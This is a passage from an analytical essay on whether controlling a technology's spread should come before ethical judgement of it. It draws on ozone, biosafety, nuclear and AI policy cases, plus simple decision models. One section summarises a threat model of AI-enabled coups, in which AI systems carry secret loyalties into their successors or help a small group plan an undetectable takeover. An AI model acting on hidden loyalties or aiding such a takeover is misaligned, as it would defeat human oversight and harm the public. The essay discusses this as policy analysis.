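The treaty's benefits come to about 170 times its costs. That ratio can't be taken literally, because the EPA counted deaths as far ahead as 2165. Economists usually discount distant benefits, and over such a long period the result depends heavily on the rate. A benefit a century away counts for about 14% of its full value at 2% a year, but less than 1% at 5%. The EPA used a fairly low rate. Sunstein's rough estimate for the whole world, which runs to 2060, puts the benefits at only about five times the costs.

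But the decision didn't depend on precise numbers, because the treaty would still have been worth signing if the EPA had overstated the benefits a hundredfold. Its analysis also showed why the United States needed other countries to act too. Acting alone was well worth the money in the short run, but it would have saved almost no ozone by 2100.

In September 1987 negotiators in Montreal agreed to halve the production and use of CFCs by 1998. They allowed poorer countries more time, and a fund that began with $400 million later helped them comply. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that didn't join. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out the main CFCs, and almost every country eventually joined.

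*Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012), by the sociologist Reiner Grundmann, disputes Sunstein's account of why this happened and objects to his use of the story to promote cost-benefit analysis of climate policy. Sunstein's own chronology also gives some reason to doubt his account. Americans had turned against aerosols long before the council's study, and in 1987 the Senate voted 80–2 for a freeze followed by deep cuts. Sunstein also quotes an economist who thought that even a comparison without numbers would have justified regulation. The study probably affected how hard the United States pushed for deep cuts more than whether it wanted a treaty.

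Suleyman says that substitutes also helped. By 1986, DuPont and other American companies had made progress on replacements for CFCs, and they began to support international limits. Their reasons remain unclear, but they may have worried about their reputations or seen a chance to sell new products where they led European rivals. Sunstein thinks the earlier American restrictions also gave them a strong incentive to look for substitutes. If so, the 1974 warning led to limited controls, which encouraged innovation and made stronger controls cheaper.

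Without the warning that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, governments would have had no reason to restrict them, because everyone thought they were safe. Consumers and American regulators were the first who could act on the warning, followed by the members of the Montreal Protocol. The analysis behind the warning led governments to write that treaty, which they needed to put the analysis fully into effect.

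Analysis can also be used against control. During the 1990s, several influential studies suggested that the Kyoto Protocol, which limited greenhouse gases, would cost the United States more than the country would gain, and it refused to ratify the treaty. The American calculation mostly left out benefits to other countries, so even a careful analysis could lead a government to reject limits that would benefit most people on Earth. Sunstein believes a better-designed climate treaty would benefit the world. Daniel Magraw, replying to a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, doubted that cost-benefit analysis was a reliable method.

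### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1974 biologists paused some of their experiments first and studied the risks afterwards. They had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is called recombinant DNA, and some of them feared they might accidentally create new diseases. That July a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the hazards better. The committee had no evidence that anyone had been harmed. It also had no power to punish anyone who ignored the request, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

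In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments judged more dangerous, and that a few experiments should wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines along these lines in 1976. It relaxed them after years passed without the accidents people had feared. This is close to what Collingridge would later recommend.

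The analysis at Asilomar replaced a halt on some genetics experiments with rules that laboratories could work under, which NIH could apply by attaching them to its grants. But even the halt needed some judgement about harm, because Berg's committee had to choose which experiments to stop.

Conditions were unusually good for a voluntary halt because few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders knew one another, almost nobody was selling a product yet, and the pause lasted only about seven months. The biologists decided jointly, as the twenty laboratories in the earlier example could. Their restraint doesn't show that competing companies would stop because a committee asked them to.

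The process would not have satisfied Genus and Stirling. The research was assessed largely by people who wanted to do it, and the organisers kept biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected to Harvard's plans for a new laboratory and called for a halt of its own. It then appointed a board of local residents, none of them specialists in the field. After months of study, the board recommended allowing the work with some extra safeguards. This was much the same conclusion the scientists had reached, but people in Cambridge could question the board's members about it.

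NIH now wants to replace the guidelines, which are nearly fifty years old. The draft it published in August 2026 would cover all biological hazards, not only recombinant DNA, and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. The public can respond to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) until 19 October.

### Gain-of-function research

Some scientists alter viruses and other pathogens in ways that could make them more dangerous, for example by helping them spread. They hope to learn which natural strains to watch and how to prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and cause a pandemic. Such an escape might be impossible to reverse, which is one reason to delay the research until the risks are clearer.

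The argument became public in late 2011 over experiments on bird flu. The United States has since changed its policy several times:

| Date | Decision | Effect on federally funded research |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Funding pause | No new money for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS |
| December 2017 | Review framework | Funding could resume, with extra review for the riskiest proposals |
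| May 2024 | Broader policy, due to start on 6 May 2025 | Review of a wider range of research |
| 5 May 2025 | Executive order | Dangerous research suspended or ended until a new policy is in place |
| 20 July 2026 | New policy | Dangerous research banned, doubtful cases reviewed |

During the 2014 pause, NIH commissioned a risk-benefit assessment from a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, which delivered more than a thousand pages. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing opponent of the paused research, complains in *The Fauci factor* (2026) that officials asked for the study only after the controversy had begun, and that nobody ever weighed the risks against the benefits. He has a point, because Gryphon put numbers on the risk of laboratory accidents but described the benefits mostly in words, so readers couldn't calculate a net benefit.

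Even so, the study changed the policy by helping the government's advisers conclude that only a small part of the research was risky enough to need special treatment. The pause had given them time to make this distinction. The 2017 framework therefore sent the riskiest proposals to a panel of senior health officials and let the rest go ahead. But the panel saw only a handful of projects in its first few years, partly because it depended on funding agencies to refer them.

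The 2024 policy would have widened the review. President Trump signed an order to replace it the day before it was due to start, when universities had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order gave officials 120 days to write a better policy. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, said at the signing that the public could now say "no, don't take this risk". In September 2025, the magazine *Reason* reported that the deadline had passed without a new policy and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky research on viruses.

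The replacement took more than fourteen months instead of four. Meanwhile, the government had the power to cut off grants and an order to use it, but no finished policy on which grants it covered. Suleyman would call this a failure of control, but the government had also failed to decide what the control was for, and more power to cut off grants wouldn't have fixed that.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that dangerous gain-of-function research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance", but reviewers need a benefit-harm analysis to find out whether this ban applies. Research counts as dangerous only if it is likely enough to have one of seven listed outcomes, such as making a pathogen easier to spread, and could also cause serious harm to society. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh any contribution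 to medicine against that harm.

Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the old rules relied more on lists of regulated pathogens than the new policy does. A list is easy to check but misses any danger not on it. Judging research by its consequences covers more dangers but leads to more disagreement. The new policy covers outcomes that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood" and leaves out those they think possible but highly unlikely. One reviewer might draw that line at a likelihood of 1% and another at 10%.

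ASPR, the federal preparedness office, says in its 2026 summary that the policy provides a "single, clear standard". RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), published six weeks after the policy, recommends that agencies adopt defined criteria for what counts as dangerous, which suggests that the standard isn't clear enough yet.

The policy does give officials ways to enforce their decisions. Researchers must state in writing whether the policy covers their work, and their institutions must certify that applications are truthful. Scientists who find that their work may have become dangerous must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Those who break the rules can lose their grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. A new review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project isn't covered.

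These powers depend on federal funding. A company that pays for its own research and takes no grants is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules, and stopping all such work would require new legislation.

Scientists who support the research also weigh benefits against harms. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather spend money on safer laboratories than risk banning work that helps detect and treat disease. If he is right, a ban could leave the country less prepared for the next pandemic. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products, but nobody can be sure beforehand which experiments will lead to one.

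Much of the system still has to be set up. The review body is due by 18 October 2026, guidance for universities by mid-November, and the universities' own review committees by mid-January 2027. The suspension from the 2025 order stays in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and the reviews can begin, so doubtful projects must wait for assessment.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove, and life on Earth generally uses only one. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and scientists think doing so is at least ten years away.

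In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. They feared that immune systems might fail to recognise these bacteria and that few natural predators could eat them, so an escaped strain might spread through people, animals and plants. They asked funders not to support the work unless strong evidence showed that it was safe. Some of them had previously hoped to create mirror life themselves, which makes their warning more credible.

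Collingridge thought that people rarely know enough to act this early. But Genus and Stirling point out that, in his view, people could sometimes avoid a big mistake by learning from a whole class of similar decisions, even if they know little about the new technology. The scientists did something like this when they reasoned from what biologists already know about immunity and about species that spread in places where they have no natural enemies.

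Their forecast could be wrong, and nobody can test it fully without making the organism. But ignoring a correct forecast would do much more harm than acting on a mistaken one. The scientists expected mirror bacteria to offer few benefits that chemists couldn't get by making mirror-image molecules without a living cell, and they didn't ask anyone to stop making those molecules. If the forecast is wrong, the world loses a scientific curiosity and perhaps some cheaper drugs. Jonas wanted to give forecasts of bad outcomes more weight than forecasts of good ones in cases like this.

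The US government has since done what they asked of funders, at least with its own money. A footnote in the July 2026 policy lists the "creation of mirror organisms" among the research it bans. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), welcomes the footnote as "in line with" what many of the scientists behind the *Science* article wanted. The older lists of pathogens would have helped little, because they couldn't include an organism nobody had made.

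Washington's control of so many research grants certainly helped, and Suleyman could reply that the warning mattered only because of that control. But American officials had been able to refuse such grants for decades, and they had no reason to use that power against mirror bacteria research until somebody analysed and explained the danger.

The ban has large gaps. It doesn't bind private funders who support institutions with no federal grants, and it can't stop another government from paying for the work. It also allows purely computational research, including the design of new organisms, unless a country or institution on an American list of concern takes part. But if the scientists' estimate is right, governments have until at least the mid-2030s to close these gaps, while few laboratories could attempt the work and no company depends on selling the results.

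## What control costs and who holds it

The American ban on mirror bacteria harms almost no one, but most controls do more harm. An export rule that keeps chips from a weapons laboratory may also keep them from a hospital, and a government that can find every secret laboratory can probably find its critics too. Suleyman's argument holds only if these harms are acceptable.

### Deciding what to restrict

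One objection to putting control first is that designing a control already requires ethical judgments. Suppose a government wants to stop amateurs from making dangerous viruses. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), suggests letting a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA, instead of allowing anybody to buy a machine that makes it. This would make an attack harder, but it would also leave a biology department in Nairobi dependent on foreign suppliers that might turn it away. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether the added safety justifies that dependence, whether universities deserve an exemption and how severely to punish a student who breaks the rule.

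A defender of Suleyman can reply that people need to agree on very little before they start controlling technology. People who disagree about privacy, property and religion can still agree that nobody should be able to kill a million people. Bostrom's argument relies on a similarly minimal agreement. He wants states to be able to stop acts that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes, and says his argument doesn't directly support wider powers.

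People can also support the same control for different reasons. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty to halt work on AI far more capable than people. They mainly fear that such a system would escape human control and cause our extinction, but they expect some supporters to care more about unemployment, war or terrorism.

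The reply works for starting negotiations, but the negotiators soon need to agree on much more. The draft treaty would ban training any model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many, so the ban would cover new models on the scale of some already in use. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up some benefits of AI, impose costs on industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They think the risk of extinction justifies these drawbacks. Someone who puts that risk at one in a thousand, instead of one in ten, might want to prevent extinction just as much and still reject the treaty.

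### Surveillance

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't have stopped people by controlling uranium, and a ban on glass would have come too late.

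His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

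- States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have varied motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

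Bostrom doubts that anyone could change human motives enough, so he concentrates on the first two features. If a single person can destroy a city, the police have to intervene while the attack is being prepared, because punishment is useless against someone who doesn't mind dying. This requires close surveillance. If the danger comes from states that gain by striking first, surveillance at home doesn't help, and a global institution has to be able to restrain them. A cheap method of starting a pandemic would require both, because one country that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger everyone else.

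Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far surveillance might go. In it, everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI software checks the recordings as they arrive, and officers look into anything suspicious. He calculates that monitoring everyone in the world this way would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

Mistakes would be a much larger problem. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, would carry out an attack like this and couldn't be deterred. He also suggests that, after the loss of a few great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To stay within that ratio, a test that caught every plotter could wrongly accuse only one innocent person in 10,000, and about 800,000 innocent people would still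 go to prison. If it wrongly accused one in a hundred, 80 million would.

Bostrom thinks some of this system may have to exist before anyone knows it is needed. A blogger might explain how to turn a laboratory's result into a weapon a week after it is published, whereas a reliable surveillance network would take years to build. A government could build the network and leave most of it switched off, but he admits this would be a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could turn on. He suggests requiring permission from several independent bodies before anyone can use it.

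We can express the choice roughly as an inequality. Leaving aside everyday effects on crime and privacy, such a system is worth having if

q × r × D > t × T.

Here q is the probability that the world is vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, r is the share of the danger that the system would remove, and D is the harm of devastation. t is how much the system raises the probability of lasting tyranny, and T is the harm of that tyranny. Nobody has a good estimate of q or t, but if devastation and lasting tyranny are equally bad, q is 10% and the system would remove half the danger, it is worth having only if it raises the probability of tyranny by less than five percentage points.

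Bostrom calls the truth of his hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages of surveillance and world government, because he considers them well known, and gives no overall verdict on whether to build them. He would start with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and better tracking of dangerous materials. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

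Suleyman warns that containment must not be so invasive that it invites a dystopia, which presumably rules out the Panopticon and allows the background checks. The difficult cases lie between them, such as the proposal by Scher and colleagues to forbid anyone to keep computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a university department or a medium-sized company could afford. Inspectors would have to look for every cluster above the limit, and probably for smaller ones too as training methods improved.

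### Concentrated power

A control that keeps a technology from most people leaves it with a few, who may use it against everyone else. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how this could happen with AI systems that outperform the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. A leader who replaced them with obedient machines would no longer face that check. The head of an AI company could have its systems build secret loyalties into their successors, which could pass those loyalties on to later systems, including ones the army uses. And a small group with sole access to the best systems could use them to plan a takeover that nobody else could detect or resist.

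Controlling spread worsens the third danger most directly. In the earlier example of twenty laboratories, halving the number able to release a technology made release less likely, but also halved the number that could notice and oppose an abuse by one of the others. Forethought advises governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

Forethought also wants companies to guard their models against theft, but it recommends that several independent institutions share the use of the most capable systems. A court or an opposition party could then use a model without having a copy it could alter. With shared use, limiting the spread of models would concentrate power less, but only if the company couldn't cut off access during a crisis. Nobody has staged such a coup, so the danger is still hypothetical, but Forethought thinks it would remain serious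 even with several competing companies.

In *Locked Down*, a commentary from the summer of 2026, Leicht writes that control over AI in the United States has been moving towards the security agencies. Officials began asking AI companies to consult them about releases, though no law required it, and he writes that the companies agreed partly because they feared something worse. When the government felt left out, it imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's models off the market. A later executive order gave the National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic spying, the job of deciding which models concern the security authorities, and much of the reasoning behind those decisions would be classified.

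Leicht thinks the security risks are real and many of the individual steps are sensible. He worries that each new incident will justify another step until outsiders can no longer question the decisions. He wants civilian agencies to keep a role, Congress to pass a law soon, and independent evaluators to become good enough that the government needs them. His proposals would be useful even if his forecast turns out to be wrong, because an agency that keeps its evidence secret is hard to correct.

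In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary, and in need of a stronger justification, if it acts on expected harm instead of demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The June order against Anthropic did at least the last two, since it cut off ordinary customers on the executive's authority alone. The first test is harder to apply to a pandemic or a nuclear war, because waiting for demonstrated harm would defeat the purpose of intervening.

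Controls can also give companies power. Under a licensing system, only approved firms could build the most advanced models. If a licence cost $10 million a year, the fee would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but 50% for one with $20 million. Licensed companies would also know more about the technology than the regulator, and could use that knowledge to influence the rules. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* calls this regulatory capture and adds that relying on a few models would spread their faults. If every employer used the same model to screen applicants, for example, one mistaken judgement could get someone rejected from every job they applied for. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) also argues that controls on the most advanced models would make the dominance of a few companies permanent.

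This is a good argument against some licences, but it doesn't show that all regulation helps the largest firms. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) calls licensing impractical and anti-competitive, but supports technical standards and a dedicated regulator to enforce them. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, argues against a general suspicion of safety rules, partly because some of the leading companies' challengers were also asking for government intervention.

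Regulators could also apply the strictest rules only to the largest developers. A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) takes this approach, and counts only five to ten American firms that make frontier systems. Small companies would then avoid the cost of compliance. But a small company may later be able to build, for much less money, a model as dangerous as today's largest. Regulators would then have to extend the strictest rules to small companies or leave some dangerous models outside them.

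### Unequal terms

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two classes. It allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to have nuclear weapons because they tested them before 1967. All the other members promise never to acquire any. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment from the five, in Article VI, to pursue disarmament, though without a deadline. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so their nuclear weapons do not violate it.

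A country without nuclear weapons can still gain from the Non-Proliferation Treaty if its neighbours don't get them either. That helps explain why so many countries joined, and the treaty has probably reduced the number that sought nuclear weapons. But the countries without them lost some bargaining power in 1995, when the members extended the treaty indefinitely. Until then, they could threaten to let it lapse if the nuclear-armed members didn't disarm.

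The nuclear powers have partly kept their promise. Bostrom puts the Cold War peak at 70,000 warheads. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate of 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian. The last treaty limiting those two arsenals expired in February 2026, and some nuclear powers are expanding their stockpiles.

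In May 2026 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document at their review conference. An early draft had stated that extending the treaty indefinitely doesn't entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), negotiators had removed that statement by the fourth revision, along with criticism of countries that were enlarging or modernising their arsenals. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said afterwards that the nuclear powers were wrong to expect others to keep their promises while neglecting their own. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* also blames the five nuclear powers in the treaty for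 the lack of new steps towards disarmament.

The conference broke down over Iran, though, not disarmament. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* explains that the United States insisted on criticising Iran's nuclear programme, while Iran rejected the criticism and wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. In 2022 the obstacle was Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian power station, and in 2015 it was a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. Inequality is part of the background to the disputes over Iran and the Middle East, because Israel has nuclear weapons and never signed the treaty, but it doesn't fully explain them.

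Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China most of the power over their AI treaty, through an executive council that could admit other countries later. They argue that the treaty would be easier to adapt if few governments had to approve each change. Unlike the nuclear powers, both countries would have to obey the same limits as everyone else. Brazil or Nigeria would therefore have less say over the rules, but wouldn't have to give up anything that other countries could keep. That is a fairer bargain than the nuclear one, provided the council doesn't later exempt its own members.

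### Forgone benefits

People harmed by a technology can often be identified, whereas people who would have benefited from one that never arrived usually don't know it. An official who approves a dangerous crop may lose her job, but few people will blame her for delaying a useful one. Officials therefore have a reason to be too cautious even when they weigh the evidence honestly.

Golden Rice, one of the best-known cases, is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and their colleagues published the first version in 2000. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow it commercially, but a Philippine court revoked that approval in 2024.

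The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman, in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million life years over roughly a decade because Golden Rice was delayed. They assumed the rice had been available since the early 2000s. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover disputed this in *Disembedding Grain* (2017). They argued that opponents hadn't kept a finished product from farmers, because breeders were still struggling to match the yields of existing varieties. Trials in the Philippines had produced disappointing harvests.

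If the losses were spread evenly, each year in which the rice wasn't ready lowers the estimate by about 140,000 life years. If it had been ready for only three of the ten years, the delay would have caused the loss of about 420,000 life years, which is much less than Wesseler and Zilberman claimed but still very large. Regulation may also have slowed the breeding itself. Potrykus blamed the special rules for genetically modified crops for most of the wait, and nobody can say exactly how quickly breeders would have solved their problems without those rules.

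The benefits of a general-purpose technology are even harder to estimate in advance, because many come from uses nobody has thought of yet. When American officials restricted encryption in the early 1990s, they could list the criminals and spies who might use it. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that encryption later became the basis of online shopping and banking. A benefit-harm analysis from 1991 would probably have missed most of those benefits.

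### Who is "we"?

Suleyman often writes about what "we" must do to contain technology. Mitcham and Fuchs, in their review for Issues in Science and Technology, object that "we" can mean himself and his co-author, AI researchers, scientists in general, the West or all of humanity. They doubt that the European Union or the United States could set rules for the whole world, and ask whether any country or international body could detect and stop dangerous AI projects everywhere.

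Mitcham and Fuchs also criticise his call for an Apollo programme for AI safety. The economist Richard Nelson once asked why a country that could put a man on the moon couldn't lift people out of poverty. A moon landing is an engineering project with a clear goal, and one agency can run it. Poverty involves people with conflicting interests who disagree about its causes and what would count as success. Mitcham and Fuchs think AI safety is much more like poverty.

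Engineers can make progress on some of the problem. Anthropic, for example, has filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and more money would probably produce better filters. The hardest part is getting competing companies and rival governments to use them when doing so is expensive, and more money for engineering can't solve that.

Suleyman accepts much of this criticism in advance. He writes that "there is no functional 'we' here", and adds, "let's build one". The landmine campaigners built something like it, but they did so by arguing that mines were wrong, and the largest military powers did not join. An AI agreement could hardly leave out the countries with the most advanced systems.

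In the book's epilogue, he also says he wants technology to develop on terms that are "democratically decided, publicly debated", with its benefits widely shared. A council of two governments could start work much sooner than a body that met this standard, but most of the people the council governed would have had no say in creating it.

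## Whether "first" follows from "necessary"

Control over a technology's spread may be necessary for judgements about it to have any effect, but it doesn't follow that people should work on control first. That depends on how much control they already have and what else they lack. A clinic needs both doctors and drugs to treat people, but if it has full shelves and no doctor, it should hire a doctor before it orders more drugs.

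Two small models can make this more precise. Their numbers are imaginary, so they illustrate the reasoning and aren't estimates of any real risk.

### Control multiplied by judgement

Let c be the chance that a decision about a technology takes effect, and let q be how much better that decision is than what would happen by default. Work on control raises c. Ethical criticism and benefit-harm analysis raise q when they help people decide better. The expected value of the decision is

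value = c × q.

If c is zero, the value is zero however wise the decision, which is what Suleyman's sentence means when we read control as a precondition. But the value is also zero, even with perfect control, if q is zero because the decision is no better than the default. Control and a better decision are each necessary for the other to matter, so we can't use necessity to choose which to work on.

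To find that out, we can compare what a little more of each would add.

| Starting point | Value now | Gain from adding 0.1 to c | Gain from adding 0.1 to q |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.1, q = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| c = 0.6, q = 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

When c is 0.1 and q is 0.5, people have a fair idea of what to do but almost no means of doing it, so more control is worth five times as much as better judgement. When c is 0.6 and q is 0.1, they can enforce most decisions but hardly know what to enforce, so better judgement is worth six times as much as more control. The American government was roughly in the second position over gain-of-function research before it finished its 2026 policy.

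Even where control comes first, it has priority only for a time. Suppose people start with c at 0.1 and q at 0.5, and have eight units of effort, each of which adds 0.1 to one or the other. If they spend all eight on control, they end with 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If they spend four on control, which makes c and q equal, and split the other four evenly, they end with 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

The comparison also assumes that a unit of control takes as much effort as a unit of judgement, but it may take far more. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, expect effective regulation of AI to be unusually difficult, even compared with past attempts to regulate new technologies, many of which failed. At the starting point that favours control, control loses its advantage if adding 0.1 to c takes more than five times as much effort as adding 0.1 to q. Suleyman emphasises both that existing controls are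 weak, which is a reason to work on them, and that better ones are difficult to build, which is a reason to put the effort elsewhere.

Control can also make things worse. If the decision is worse than the default, so that q is −0.2, raising c from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the expected loss from 0.06 to 0.12. A government that mistakenly bans a safe and nutritious crop does more harm if its inspectors enforce the ban effectively.

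So far c and q have been independent, but better arguments sometimes lead to more control, as they did when campaigners won a treaty against landmines. Suppose some work of criticism adds 0.1 to q and also adds 0.07 to c. Starting from c = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the value rises from 0.05 to 0.17 × 0.6 = 0.102, which is slightly more than it would gain from direct work on control. So even where control is scarce, criticism can raise the value more than direct work would if it produces about two-thirds as much control. Control can also raise q, because an inspector with the right to enter a laboratory may learn things that outside critics can't.

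### Holding a technology back to study it

This multiplication leaves out time, and Suleyman's best reason for early control is that people may be unable to undo the spread of a technology. Suppose, then, that a new technology has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to society and a 20% chance of being worth −30, and that nobody can withdraw it after its release. Releasing it now is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

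Holding it back for a year costs 1, and gives scientists time to find out which case is true. If the technology turns out to be harmful, the government never releases it and society gets 0. This is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − 1 = 7.

| | Nobody studies the technology | Scientists study it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can hold it back | 2 | 2 |
| The government holds it back for a year | 1 | 7 |

If scientists study the technology but nobody can hold it back, they may discover the harm but can't prevent it, so their work adds nothing, as Suleyman would predict. If the government holds the technology back for a year but nobody studies it, the gamble is the same afterward and still worth taking, but society has lost 1 by waiting. Control alone is therefore worse than doing nothing. The gain of 5 over immediate release requires both control and study, so there's no sensible way to divide it between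 them.

The government must be able to impose the delay before the study is finished, which supports the advice to start building controls early. But the government also needs a rough idea of the danger before it imposes a delay. If p is the chance of harm, delay and study avert an expected loss of 30p and impose a loss of 1, so they beat immediate release only if p is above about 3%. A government that held back every invention for a year would lose out whenever p was lower. The sensible order is a quick analysis, then a temporary hold on the few technologies that look dangerous, then a careful analysis. The biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 did much the same.

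Real controls leak and real studies miss things. Let k be the chance that the hold works and d the chance that the study recognises a harmful technology, and assume that society bears the cost of 1 in any case and the study never condemns a safe technology. The value becomes

1 + 6 × k × d,

where 6 is the expected harm of 0.2 × 30. Control and analysis multiply each other here as well. To beat immediate release, k × d has to be more than one-sixth. A hold that works half the time and a study that catches half the harmful cases just manage it, with a value of 2.5.

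A delay may also be useful even if nobody learns anything from it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, note that slower growth gives people time to pass laws, develop vaccines or do safety research that would reduce the harm. In the example, control without further study is better than immediate release if the year's delay reduces the possible harm from 30 to less than 25. Suleyman could fairly say that he wants control largely to allow time for this kind of work.

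### Option value

Economists have studied this kind of decision since the 1970s, starting with land. A landowner who leaves an old forest standing this year can still clear it next year, but can't get it back once it's cleared. A simple cost-benefit study compares clearing the forest today with preserving it forever, and leaves out the option of waiting to learn what the forest is worth. Arrow and Fisher called the value of waiting to learn "quasi-option value" in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

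*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, defines the term as the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate commitment. In the technology example, waiting is worth 7, releasing the technology now is worth 2 and banning it forever is worth 0, so the quasi-option value is 7 − 2 = 5.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) restates Arrow and Fisher's model and shows that an irreversible step is justified only if the gain from acting now exceeds the expected loss from cases where the decision-maker would later want to reverse the step but couldn't. In the example, that loss is 6, and releasing the technology now gains only 1 by avoiding the delay.

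The theory doesn't always favour delay. As the OECD points out, people gain nothing by waiting if they can't resolve their ignorance. Graham-Tomasi adds that learning has no value when no possible finding would change the decision. If every government would ban a weapon whatever the scientists found, further study would waste money, and the effort should go into enforcing the ban.

Waiting can have irreversible effects too. The OECD notes that a government may never recover the money it spends on cutting emissions, but may allow permanent warming if it waits. If a medical technology is delayed by a year, people may die whom it would have saved. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, warns that people who delay may also miss the period when acting would have worked. The cost of holding a technology back has to include all of these losses, which may make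 it much larger than 1.

There is little evidence on how large option value is in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified protecting more forest, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to count the benefits to other countries. By contrast, in a survey of only 158 people about improving the water in an Iowa lake, respondents valued waiting a year to learn more at over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. We can't infer much from either result about AI or synthetic biology, where the possible harms are larger and the chances of learning are different.

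It's also easy to exaggerate how irreversible technologies are. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, assumes that once people learn to build bombs, they will always know how. But American weapons makers forgot how to make FOGBANK, a material used in nuclear warheads. The assumption is close enough to the truth, though, for an open-weight model on thousands of private computers.

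### How fast to adopt a transformative technology

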